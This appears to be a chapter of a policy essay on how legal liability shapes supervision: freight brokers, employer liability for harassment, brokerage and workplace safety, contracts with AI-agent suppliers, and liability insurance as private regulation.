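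Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer on an Illinois highway. The broker C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's carrier, Caribe Transport II. Montgomery sued the driver, the carrier and the broker, which he accused of negligent hiring. C.H. Robinson relied on a federal law that overrides many state rules about trucking but lets states regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Two federal appeals courts had already sided with brokers on this question. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride*, one of them reasoned that a broker's choice of carrier does not concern motor vehicles because the broker does not own or operate the trucks.

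In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, decided on May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view and allowed negligent-hiring claims against brokers under state law. The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, called the case "close" in a concurring opinion. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) says the concurrence left brokers two ways to limit their liability. They can show that they vetted the carrier reasonably, or that their choice was not a close enough cause of the crash.

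A claim like Montgomery's avoids the control paradox, because a broker can check a carrier's safety record without directing its drivers. But such a claim covers only the first of the four activities that make up supervision. Once the truck has left, a broker may still create evidence of control by setting the driver's route or monitoring rest breaks, which it may avoid by doing nothing.

What the vetting consists of also matters. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) advises brokers to document their vetting, set a reasonable selection policy and ask hard questions. The documents would help a broker in court even if they had no effect on which carriers it chose. The roads become safer only if carriers with poor safety records lose business or improve, and the decision is too recent to tell from crash figures whether that is happening.

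### The condition for losing supervision

In the hauler example, the company's only gain from the checks was a lower risk of dumping. Suppose the trackers also help the company schedule its loads, a benefit worth $25,000 a year. If the law never made the company liable for the hauler, it would install the trackers, because they cost only $20,000. Under the control test, installing them raises the damages the two firms expect to pay from $10,000 to $20,000. The trackers would then leave the company $5,000 worse off, so it doesn't install them. Here the control test produces less supervision than having no vicarious liability would.

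The other routes to liability can reverse that choice. The company does better to install the trackers if, without them, it would have more than a 12.5% chance of having to pay what the hauler cannot. If the trackers did not also help with scheduling, that chance would have to be more than 75%.

In general, a control test discourages supervision if

rise in expected damages from taking control > other benefits of supervision − cost of supervision.

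The left side measures the damages that both firms expect to pay, after allowing for the accidents that supervision prevents. It can be positive only if the contractor cannot pay in full and the firm has a good chance of escaping liability by not supervising. If the contractor can pay, or the firm is equally liable whether or not it supervises, effective supervision reduces expected damages and the control test does not discourage it. The condition applies only to supervision that a court would treat as control, so a firm can still check a contractor's safety record before signing.

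## Employers, harassment law and brokerage supervision: what firms did when made to answer for staff

A company can sometimes avoid liability for a contractor by giving up control of the work. It can't easily do this with its own staff, because it needs to direct them, but it may argue that an employee who caused harm was acting outside the scope of the job.

### Liability for acts the employer forbade

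The London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers a card saying they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another ...". One of them drove across the path of a rival's omnibus anyway and caused an accident. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had done this for the company's purposes, but not if he had done it for his own. The jury found against the company, and a higher court upheld the verdict.

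Serving the employer's interests is not enough to make the employer liable. Blackburn, one of the judges, gave the example of a footman who takes charge of the horses because he thinks his master would want it. The master is not liable, because driving is not part of a footman's job.

American courts applied the same rule to forbidden acts. In *Heenrich v. Pullman Palace Car Co* (1884, OpenJurist), a railway passenger was injured when a porter's pistol went off. The federal court in Oregon said that a master is liable for what a servant does in the general course of the job, even against orders.

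Employers therefore get less protection from their own rules than people who hire contractors do. Jerry Clark, the hearing-aid seller, owed nothing for faxes sent outside the area he had set. The omnibus company had to pay even though its driver had ignored the limit on his card, so it had a reason to check whether its drivers obeyed the rules.

Some courts have gone further and held employers liable for acts that served none of the employer's purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk seaman returning from shore leave to a Coast Guard ship in a floating drydock in Brooklyn turned some wheels on the drydock wall. This flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks. Judge Friendly held the government liable because a business should answer for accidents "characteristic of its activities". His reasoning concerns fairness more than prevention. It is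 hard to see how supervision would have stopped the seaman. A lock on the valves would have, but the Coast Guard did not own the drydock.

### The harassment rulings of 1998

Workplace harassment is a better test of whether liability leads to supervision, because US law gives employers a defense if they took reasonable care to prevent harassment.

Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, from 1985 to 1990. Two supervisors, Bill Terry and David Silverman, repeatedly harassed the female lifeguards. According to Faragher's complaint, Silverman once said, "Date me or clean the toilets for a year." Faragher sued the city under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998).

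Justice Souter first considered whether the harassment by the supervisors, Terry and Silverman, fell within the scope of their employment. He saw some reason to say that it did, since employers know that harassment happens and could treat it as a cost of doing business. But the two supervisors had served no interest of the city. A broad view of scope would also have undermined the courts' rule that only negligent employers were liable for harassment by ordinary co-workers.

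Souter relied instead on a rule in an older Restatement that makes an employer liable if the employment relationship helped the employee commit the wrong. A worker can tell an offensive colleague to go away, but saying that to a supervisor who sets her shifts is riskier. He added that employers have more opportunity to screen, train and monitor supervisors than they have with ordinary workers.

Souter gave employers a defense to stay consistent with the Court's 1986 ruling that they are not automatically liable for harassment by supervisors. Justice Kennedy adopted the same rule that day in *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Kimberly Ellerth said that a manager had threatened to make her life at the company "very hard or very easy". She was promoted anyway, and she never reported the manager, although she knew the company had a policy against harassment. The Court held that she did not have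 to prove the company was negligent, but that the company could try to prove the defense.

| Who harassed the worker | When the employer is liable |
|---|---|
| A supervisor who also dismissed, demoted or reassigned the worker as part of the harassment | Always, however careful the employer was |
| A supervisor who took no such action | Unless the employer proves that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid harm |
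| A co-worker | Only if the employer knew or should have known, and failed to act |

The employer has to prove both parts of the defense. Taken literally, this means an employer with excellent procedures can still be liable if the victim complains at once, because it cannot show that she failed to use them. An employer is safest if its procedures look reasonable and the victim does not complain. Kennedy wanted the rule to encourage employers to create complaint procedures and workers to use them, but an employer gains more from creating the procedures than from workers using them.

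The defense is also more generous than the scheme Arlen and Kraakman proposed, under which a firm that monitors properly still pays a substantial penalty.

### Procedures spread before the defense existed

Most employers already had these programs before the rulings, so the rulings cannot explain why they adopted them. By 1997, 95% of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 75% had mandatory training, according to Kalev (2020).

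Earlier legal pressure probably had more effect. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had urged employers since 1980 to take steps to prevent harassment, and in 1991 Congress let victims of discrimination claim compensatory and punitive damages. But the Supreme Court had said in 1986 that a grievance procedure would not automatically protect an employer. Companies seem to have adopted procedures in the hope that courts would give them credit for doing so, as the Court did in 1998.

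Surveys of federal workers show little sign that harassment fell as training and grievance procedures spread. Both were almost unknown in the federal government in 1980. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had taken a course, and by 1994 four in five knew how to make a formal complaint. The share of women who said they had experienced at least one of six forms of harassment in the previous two years was 42% in both 1980 and 1987, and 44% in 1994. Training might have made women more likely to recognize harassment and report it in a survey, but asking about specific acts should have limited that effect.

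### Which programs helped

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) uses the share of managers who are women as an indirect measure of harassment. Women often leave their jobs after someone harasses them, so a program that reduces harassment should raise that share.

In 2002 Dobbin and Kalev surveyed 805 private employers about when they had adopted each program. They matched the answers with staffing figures that employers had reported to the EEOC every year since 1971. They compared each employer's figures before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry. They had an average of at least seven years of figures after each program began.

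| Program | Average change in women's share of management | Where the changes were clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fell for Asian-American women, with no clear change for other groups | Fell for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in workplaces with the fewest women managers |
| Training for managers | Rose for white, black and Asian-American women | Rose for white women in workplaces with few women managers, and for the other three groups in workplaces with the most |
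| Training for all employees | Fell for white women | Fell for white women in workplaces with the most women managers |

Training managers brought modest but worthwhile gains. In workplaces where women held the fewest management jobs, it raised white women's share of those jobs by about 16%, which would raise a 5% share to about 5.8%. Where women held more than 37.5% of management jobs, it raised the share of each of the other three groups by 14% to 16%. The training did not make grievance procedures work better.

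The content of the programs may explain the difference. Employee training usually lists forbidden acts and punishments, and treats trainees as potential harassers. Some experiments found that men already inclined to harass scored worse after this kind of training. Manager training, by contrast, teaches people to notice signs of harassment and step in.

Under a grievance procedure, the employer relies on victims to report harassment, and they often have good reason not to. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of the women who had filed a complaint said they had faced retaliation. Complaints rarely led the employer to move or dismiss the harasser. Dobbin and Kalev also cite studies in which women who complained ended up with worse careers and health than women who did not.

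Women's share of management is an imperfect measure of harassment, because women leave jobs or miss promotions for many other reasons. An employer might also introduce a grievance procedure because harassment is already driving women out, and the departures would then look like an effect of the procedure. This would not easily explain the gains after manager training, unless employers with more harassment tended to choose grievance procedures and those with less tended to choose manager training.

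Dobbin and Kalev tested another explanation, that manager training helped only by signaling that the company valued equality. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it did not. Their figures end in 2002, only four years after the rulings, so they are better evidence about the programs that employers cite in their defense than about what the defense led employers to do.

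### Do courts check whether the procedures work?

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), argue that employers' procedures become symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in court. Personnel staff adopt grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies partly to show that the company obeys the law. As these become common, judges start to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer and may accept them without asking whether they prevent anything. Edelman and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", because the organizations the law is supposed to govern end up shaping what it requires.

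In a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act, employers were much more likely to win if the judge relied uncritically on the existence of such procedures. Employers with procedures may have won partly because they discriminated less, though Dobbin and Kalev's results make that harder to believe, at least for grievance procedures. Nearly all the opinions came before June 1998, so they cannot show how judges applied the new defense.

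The best reply to Edelman is the Supreme Court's ruling against Boca Raton. The city had adopted a harassment policy in 1986 but never gave it to the beach staff, and Terry and Silverman did not know it existed. City officials did not try to keep track of what the supervisors were doing, and the policy did not assure victims that they could complain to someone other than the harasser. The Court held that no court could find that the city had taken reasonable care, so having a written policy was not enough.

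Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the city should have had a chance to defend itself. When a former lifeguard finally wrote to the personnel director in April 1990, the city investigated and punished both men by making them choose between an unpaid suspension and the loss of annual leave.

Still, Boca Raton's mistakes were unusually easy to see. Another employer could fix two of them by emailing the policy to everyone and adding a sentence about whom to contact. A court would find it much harder to tell whether managers discouraged complaints or ignored harassment they saw. The TCPA's defense for firms with reasonable procedures poses the same problem. Edelman's argument is therefore most worrying when an employer's paperwork is in order.

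### Stockbrokers and the duty to supervise

Securities law regulates supervision more directly. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates American brokers, requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff that is reasonably designed to make them comply with the law. FINRA can discipline a firm for neglecting this duty. In December 2014, the rule replaced an older one that imposed a similar duty.

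Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016) covers the 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. FINRA's public database lists customer disputes, regulatory penalties and other events for each adviser. Many of these do not prove wrongdoing, so Egan and colleagues counted only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including regulatory offenses and disputes resolved in the customer's favor.

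About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. In the published version of their study (2019), Egan and colleagues found that roughly a third of these were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, place and year. Firms that wanted to avoid misconduct could therefore have learned a lot by checking applicants' records.

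All brokerage firms had a duty to supervise their advisers, but the share of advisers with a record of misconduct varied greatly between firms. It was more than one in seven at Oppenheimer & Co. and about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Part of that gap reflects hiring, because advisers keep their records when they change firms. But advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives and officers had records themselves. This suggests that misconduct depends partly on who is in charge of supervision, though firms with such executives may also attract dishonest staff.

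Many firms acted when they found misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed misconduct in one year had left their firm by the next, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that paid less and already employed more advisers with records of misconduct. Those firms were also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct. To check whether these patterns depended on who chose to change jobs, Egan and colleagues looked at advisers whose firms had closed, all of whom needed new jobs, and found similar results.

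So when a firm disciplined an adviser, it protected its own customers but often passed the risk to another firm's customers. Liability might have discouraged the second firm from hiring the adviser, but the payments were not always large enough. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000, and settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, or less than $800 for each of its roughly 650,000 advisers. That average leaves out fines and lost business, and a firm with many bad advisers would pay far more than $800 for each of them. Such a firm could still make a profit if its customers did not know how to look up an adviser's record.

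Egan and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people.

The study cannot show how much misconduct the duty to supervise prevents, because every firm was subject to it. It does show that large differences in misconduct between firms can persist for years under a direct duty.

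### Workplace deaths and the cost of insurance

Under workers' compensation, an American employer pays for work injuries through insurance, whether or not anyone was at fault. This isn't vicarious liability, because the injured worker doesn't have to prove that a colleague did anything wrong. But it shows how making employers pay regularly for a type of harm, with insurers tracking the claims, can reward safety. A safer employer can expect lower premiums, particularly if it is large enough for the insurer to base the price on that employer's own claims.

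Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of households with federal data on deaths at work and estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Insurance could also make workers less careful, since it covers part of their loss, but they concluded that the incentive from higher premiums at least offset this.

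That is a large effect for a system that leaves workers and taxpayers with much of the cost of injuries. By one estimate, employers pay only about 20% of the financial cost of work injuries and illnesses through workers' compensation. It may matter more that employers pay regularly than that they pay in full, but the estimate of deaths is based on about one year of data, which is too little to show whether this is true.

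The results for nonfatal injuries are less encouraging. *Workplace Safety Laws and Injury Rates*, by Smitha and colleagues, lists several earlier studies that found higher injury rates where benefits were higher. This may be because workers report more injuries, or stay off work longer, when benefits are better. An employer or a worker can leave a sprained back unreported, but a death is much harder to hide, so the figures on deaths are a better guide to whether workplaces became safer.

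Employers can also reduce their premiums without making anyone safer. Insurers charge more for dangerous jobs, so a firm pays less if it lists a roofer as an office worker. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used federal accident investigations to identify deadly tasks outside employees' official duties. When states raised the cost of workers' compensation, workers earned more for the risk of dying in such tasks. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that firms widely misclassify jobs to avoid insurance costs.

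### When supervision is more than paperwork

Employers have the most reason to prevent harm when it can be counted and they regularly have to pay for it. Deaths at work come closest to meeting both conditions. Harassment meets neither, because most victims never complain and the employer may have a complete defense against those who do. Brokerage is somewhere in between, because customers can see a loss in their accounts and FINRA publishes the disputes, but a customer who does not understand what went wrong may never start one.

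These comparisons are rough because the three areas differ in many other ways. For example, a company may know better how to put a guard on a machine than how to change the way a manager treats people.

The terms of a defense also affect which kind of supervision an employer buys. Suppose an employer expects to pay $100,000 a year for harassment by its supervisors. A written policy and a complaint form cost $5,000 a year and prevent no harassment. Training managers costs another $12,000 and reduces it by 30%. The table gives the employer's total yearly cost under two versions of the defense.

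| What the employer does | If documents remove all liability | If documents halve liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Documents only | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Documents and manager training | $17,000 | $52,000 |

An employer that can remove all its liability with documents gains nothing by training its managers. If documents only halve its liability, training pays for itself because the employer still bears part of the cost of each incident. A court could produce the same result by refusing the defense to any employer that had not trained its managers. But the court would have to know that manager training works and employee training does not, and Dobbin and Kalev needed three decades of records to find that out. Anyone writing a compliance defense for businesses that deploy AI agents would also have to choose between reducing liability only partly and requiring specific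 precautions, probably with much less evidence about which precautions work.

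## Passing the cost on by contract

A business that has to pay for harm done by its AI agent may be able to recover the money from the agent's supplier. This depends mostly on the contract between them, which can move the cost to a company that is better or worse than the business at preventing the harm.

### What the clauses can and cannot do

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability, and often its legal costs. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other, commonly to a year's fees. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will work as its documentation describes. A disclaimer excludes promises that the law would otherwise add to the contract.

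None of these clauses removes the deployer's liability to an injured stranger, who never agreed to them. Suppose Dish had used an AI agent whose maker promised to cover all of Dish's liability. Krakauer could still have collected the whole judgment from Dish, and Dish would have borne the loss if the maker had gone bankrupt. A cap on the maker's liability in its contract with Dish would not have limited a claim by Krakauer against the maker, though Krakauer would have needed a legal ground for that claim.

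A contract binds those who accept it, so a deployer may have waived some of its own claims against the developer. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict such waivers.

### A $1,000,000 loss and a $50,000 cap

Suppose a property company pays $50,000 a year for an AI agent that sorts repair requests and books plumbers. The agent wrongly closes a report of a leaking pipe, and the water does $1,000,000 of damage to the shop next door. The law makes the property company pay. If the supplier broke its contract, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the property company recovers $50,000 and bears the other $950,000.

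The supplier has 1,000 customers like this one, each with a 2% chance of such a flood in any year. It could spend $2,000,000 a year on better testing, and each property company could spend $4,000 a year to have someone read the closed reports. Either measure would halve the chance of a flood, whether or not the other was in place, and both are worth their cost. The table shows how much each party would save by acting alone.

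| Contract | Supplier pays per flood | Property company pays per flood | Supplier's yearly saving from testing | Each property company's yearly saving from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000,000 | $0 |
| Cap of $50,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $500,000 | $9,500 |
| Supplier owes nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

With a full indemnity, the supplier pays for testing but the property companies have no reason to read the reports. With the cap they read the reports, but the supplier doesn't test. It bears 5% of each loss, so testing would have to cost less than 5% of the harm it prevents. (The supplier might still test to protect its reputation, if customers hear about the floods.)

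A better contract could get the missing precaution taken. A supplier that gives a full indemnity could require its customers to read the closed reports and refuse to indemnify those who don't. Under the cap, the customers could fund the testing by each paying $2,000 more in fees. But no single customer would pay the full $2,000,000, and customers may be unable to tell whether the supplier has done the testing.

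### When passing the cost on helps

Moving a loss by contract does little damage if the party that takes it on can pay and can prevent the harm at least as well as the party that passes it on. The move is useful if the party taking on the loss can prevent the harm more cheaply. If floods happen because the AI agent misreads plain English, the supplier can fix the fault once for everybody, while 1,000 property companies would each have to catch the mistakes by hand.

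An indemnity from a party that can't pay is much less useful. Many AI agents come from small firms that build on another company's model. If such a firm promises unlimited cover but owns only $300,000, the property company still bears $700,000 of the loss from the flood. The property company may also have stopped reading the reports because it thought the indemnity protected it. The indemnities that the FCC advised sellers to get from their telemarketers had the same weakness.

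The party that takes on the loss also needs to see what the AI agent does and what it is used for. A supplier whose software runs on the customer's computers may never learn which reports the agent closed, or that the customer has also given the agent control of the water supply.

Suppliers have good reasons to want a cap. At a 2% risk, a full indemnity for the flood would cost $20,000 a year on average, which is 40% of the fee. The supplier may not know whether a customer manages two apartments or a hospital. One bad update could also cause a hundred floods in a week. A supplier that promised to pay for all of them might go bankrupt, and its indemnity would then be worth little.

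### What the large suppliers offer

In a March 2025 benchmark by the contract-analysis firm TermScout and CodeX, a legal technology center at Stanford, 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability. But only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, such as a claim that the AI copied someone's work, and only 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation. These figures cover AI products in general, not just AI agents.

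Clauses written for AI agents are newer. Google Cloud added its first in April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates OpenAI's to September 30, 2026. The table compares the standard terms for business customers in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google Cloud's July 2026 terms. OpenAI's cap comes from the May 2025 version of its main business agreement, and Google Cloud's comes from its general terms of service.

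| Supplier | What it indemnifies | Usual cap | Who is responsible for what the AI agent does | Who handles human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims | Payments over the past 12 months | The customer | The customer, who must set limits and review actions |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims | Fees over the past 12 months | The customer, as for all activity under its account | The customer, who decides where it is appropriate |
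| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims | Fees over the past 12 months | The customer, "solely" | The customer, who must supervise AI agents in production |

The intellectual property indemnity is an example of a helpful transfer. The developer chose the training data and its customers can't inspect it, so the developer is better placed to avoid copying. The indemnity also encourages customers to be careful, because OpenAI and Google Cloud both refuse to pay if the customer ignored or switched off the filters and citation tools they provide.

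Under Google Cloud's terms, the company's indemnity can cover the output of Gemini Enterprise, a product for building and running AI agents, but "output" does not include an agent's actions. Google may therefore pay a novelist whose prose an agent copies in an advertisement, but the customer is responsible if the agent sends it to 10,000 people who had asked not to receive advertisements.

Suppliers can fairly argue that the customer decides what access and instructions an AI agent gets. A property company that lets its AI agent close reports without a check has taken a risk that the supplier didn't choose. But the terms treat an AI agent that follows a careless instruction the same as one that ignores a clear one. The developer is usually better placed to fix the second problem, but its contract gives it little financial reason to.

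#### Less than the cap

The property company might not recover even its $50,000. The cap only limits how much the supplier can owe, so the company would first have to show that the supplier broke a promise. Anthropic does not promise that its service is accurate or free of errors. OpenAI did promise in its 2025 agreement that the service would broadly match its documentation, which gives customers a possible basis for a claim. Both companies exclude indirect and consequential losses, and a supplier might argue that these include damages owed to a neighboring shop. The last row of the flood table may therefore be closer to the usual result than the middle row.

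Liability limits are even lower for products still in testing, when their faults are least understood. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and Google Cloud generally pays no more than $25,000 for previews. OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services in its 2025 agreement.

#### Indemnities in the other direction

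Customers give indemnities too, and these are exempt from the usual caps. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover claims related to their own applications, their content, or any use that breaches the agreement. ConductAtlas recorded the same exemption from the cap in 2026. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to uses that its policies forbid, unless Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the problem.

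If the property company had built its own AI agent on one of these models and the shop sued the developer, the developer might be able to recover the whole $1,000,000 from the property company. If the shop sued the property company instead, that company could recover at most $50,000 from the developer. In October 2026 Google Cloud extended its customers' indemnity to cover breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

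### Do contracts carry supervision?

A contract can require customers to supervise an AI agent as well as to cover losses. OpenAI makes customers responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. But customers owe this duty to OpenAI, which doesn't pay for most of the harm and so has little reason to check that they comply. The clause might matter more after an accident. An injured person could cite it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done, and OpenAI could demand an indemnity if the customer had breached it.

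Specific duties are easier to enforce. Google Cloud requires customers who use its tool for detecting money laundering to have trained compliance staff investigate and evaluate the results, and it can suspend a customer it suspects of not doing so. IPsoft forbids customers to use its AI features for automated decisions with legal effects unless qualified people review the decisions. If a supplier can switch off the product and finds out about a breach, it has a stronger and faster sanction than a lawsuit.

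Deployers also need information from their suppliers. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave customers a copy of its latest independent audit on request, up to once a year. The audit covered security controls, so a property company could use it to assess whether outsiders can steal its data, but not how often the AI agent closes the wrong report.

Suppliers have more power to watch their customers. Anthropic may keep and review data on how customers use certain models, and its customers must answer reasonable requests for information about whether they follow its usage policy. This monitoring could prevent some harm, particularly deliberate misuse, but it is less likely to catch a wrongly closed repair report, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the leak.

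Requiring notice of accidents could help more. Anthropic's customers must tell it promptly if they think someone has broken into their account. If customers had to report harmful mistakes by AI agents, and the supplier had to warn its other customers, 1,000 property companies could learn from the first flood. The supplier is often the only party that can see the same fault at several customers.

### Large and small deployers

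A large deployer can ask for these things before it signs. It can make suppliers compete for its business, and it has lawyers to negotiate a higher liability cap and engineers to test the product. A small business usually accepts the standard terms as written. Those terms leave room for negotiation. Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign, and OpenAI has a separate agreement for US federal agencies. But companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so it is hard to tell how often large customers get better supervision and how often they just get a higher cap.

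Even the standard terms can favor larger customers. OpenAI mentions administrators' access to usage logs for ChatGPT Enterprise but not for ChatGPT Business, which smaller companies tend to buy. Its indemnity for output lists Enterprise customers and those who build on its models, but not Business customers. Google Cloud lets customers run their own benchmark tests but forbids them to let a third party do it. That ban matters little to a bank with its own engineers, but a small property company might need to hire an outside specialist to run the tests.

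A cap based on fees has a similar effect. A company that pays $5,000,000 a year in fees can recover up to that amount, while one that pays $5,000 can recover only $5,000, even if its AI agent floods the same shop. The small company is also less likely to be able to pay the remaining $995,000 of the shop's loss. If it owns $200,000 and has no insurance, the shop can't recover most of its loss.

Small deployers may still benefit from what large ones demand. If a bank insists on an approval step before an AI agent can make a payment, the supplier may find it cheaper to build the step into the product for everyone, whereas a higher cap on the supplier's liability would protect only the bank that negotiated it.

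## Passing the cost on to insurers

If the supplier of an AI agent won't pay for harm the agent causes, the deployer can buy insurance. An injured stranger is then more likely to be compensated, because the insurer can pay even if the deployer can't. But insurance may also give the deployer less reason to supervise the agent.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes several tools liability insurers have against it. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, or make each customer pay the first part of any loss (the deductible). It can also inspect the customer's business, make certain precautions a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the customer.

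Suppose the property company from the flood example can recover nothing from its supplier. As before, paying someone $4,000 a year to read the closed repair reports halves its 2% chance of a $1,000,000 flood. The table shows what the company expects to spend each year on premiums, checks and its own share of any loss. For simplicity, the insurer has no running costs or profit, and the standard premium is the price for a company that doesn't check.

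| Insurance | Yearly cost without checks | Yearly cost with checks | Saving from checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |
| Full cover at a standard premium | $20,000 | $24,000 | −$4,000 |
| Standard premium with a $250,000 deductible | $20,000 | $21,500 | −$1,500 |
| Full cover at a premium that reflects the checks | $20,000 | $14,000 | $6,000 |

A standard premium removes the incentive to check, but insurers can restore it by basing the premium on the company's checks. A deductible would also make checking worthwhile, but only if it exceeded $400,000, which a small company might not be able to pay.

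To offer the last kind of policy, the insurer has to know which customers really do the checks. If finding out costs more than $6,000 per customer, it uses up the whole saving.

Insurance can also give a company more reason to supervise. If the property company has only $200,000 in assets and no insurance, checking reduces its expected payments by $2,000 a year, so it won't check. With full cover, checking could cut its premium by $10,000. But a company that expects to lose only $4,000 a year has little reason to pay $20,000 for insurance, unless the law or a customer requires it.

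### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers sometimes have better information than the government and could encourage safety more effectively. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarizes two reasons Ben-Shahar and Logue give for insurers to want fewer accidents, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it saves by preventing an accident. Lower losses also let it cut its premiums and take customers from its rivals. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

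Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) are skeptical that insurers act as regulators. They argue that an insurer that gets customers to take as much care as they would without insurance is only limiting the carelessness that insurance encourages. In the table, the best policy gives the property company the same $6,000 incentive to check that it had when it was uninsured. To count as a regulator, an insurer has to make customers more careful than they would be uninsured. That could happen if the customer has few assets, or if the insurer knows about a precaution that the customer doesn't.

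A liability insurer pays for successful claims, which may be only part of the harm, so it can save money by helping customers defeat claims. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, calls this the most severe failure of regulation by insurance. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh on policies that cover employers against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. This resembles the harassment programs that protected employers in court without helping women stay in their jobs.

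### Police, directors and computer security

#### Police departments

Many American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over their police officers' conduct. The policies often cover even intentional acts such as assault, so the moral hazard could be serious. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), the legal scholar John Rappaport summarizes his qualitative research on how insurers respond.

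Rappaport found that insurers took part in all four activities of supervision. They helped write rules on matters such as strip searches, and helped pay for simulators that train officers in the use of force. They audited police departments by reading internal documents and riding along with officers, and one sent people to listen to gossip in bars where police drink. Some pressed departments to correct or dismiss officers who seemed likely to attract lawsuits. In extreme cases, towns closed their police forces after insurers withdrew cover.

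This is good evidence that insurers can change how an organization supervises its staff. But it doesn't show how much police misconduct fell, and Rappaport leaves that question to later research. (Early studies of the simulators did find fewer unjustified shootings.)

Insurers had less influence over small towns, whose premiums were too low to pay for close monitoring and whose claims were too rare to base prices on. They also did little about wrongful convictions, which lead to lawsuits only years later. As far as Rappaport could tell, insurers did not charge more to departments that failed to record interrogations on video, although recording helps prevent false confessions.

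#### Company directors

Directors' and officers' insurance covers a company's leaders when shareholders or others sue them. Trout reports that Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) showed that these insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing. One possible reason is that the leaders who choose the policy are also the people it protects. They may not want close monitoring, and they can use the company's money to pay a higher premium instead.

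#### Computer security

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and other attacks. It hoped that insurers would find out which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security.

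Most cyber insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, much like the standard premium in the table. They relied on long questionnaires about its security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Insurers also lacked good data, partly because companies left many attacks unreported. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

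Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because plaintiffs could use them against the customer. Arlen and Kraakman identified the same problem with monitoring, but here it is the insurer that has a reason not to investigate.

Tech Policy Press is more positive, and credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes required it, but say insurers struggled to make sure customers set it up properly and kept using it.

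#### Why the results differ

Police insurers have an easier job than cyber insurers in some ways. Police departments do similar work to one another, so an insurer can hire retired officers who know what to look for. When an officer uses too much force, the injury is usually obvious and the lawsuit follows fairly soon. A cyber insurer has to assess many different computer networks, and attackers change their methods when companies improve their defenses.

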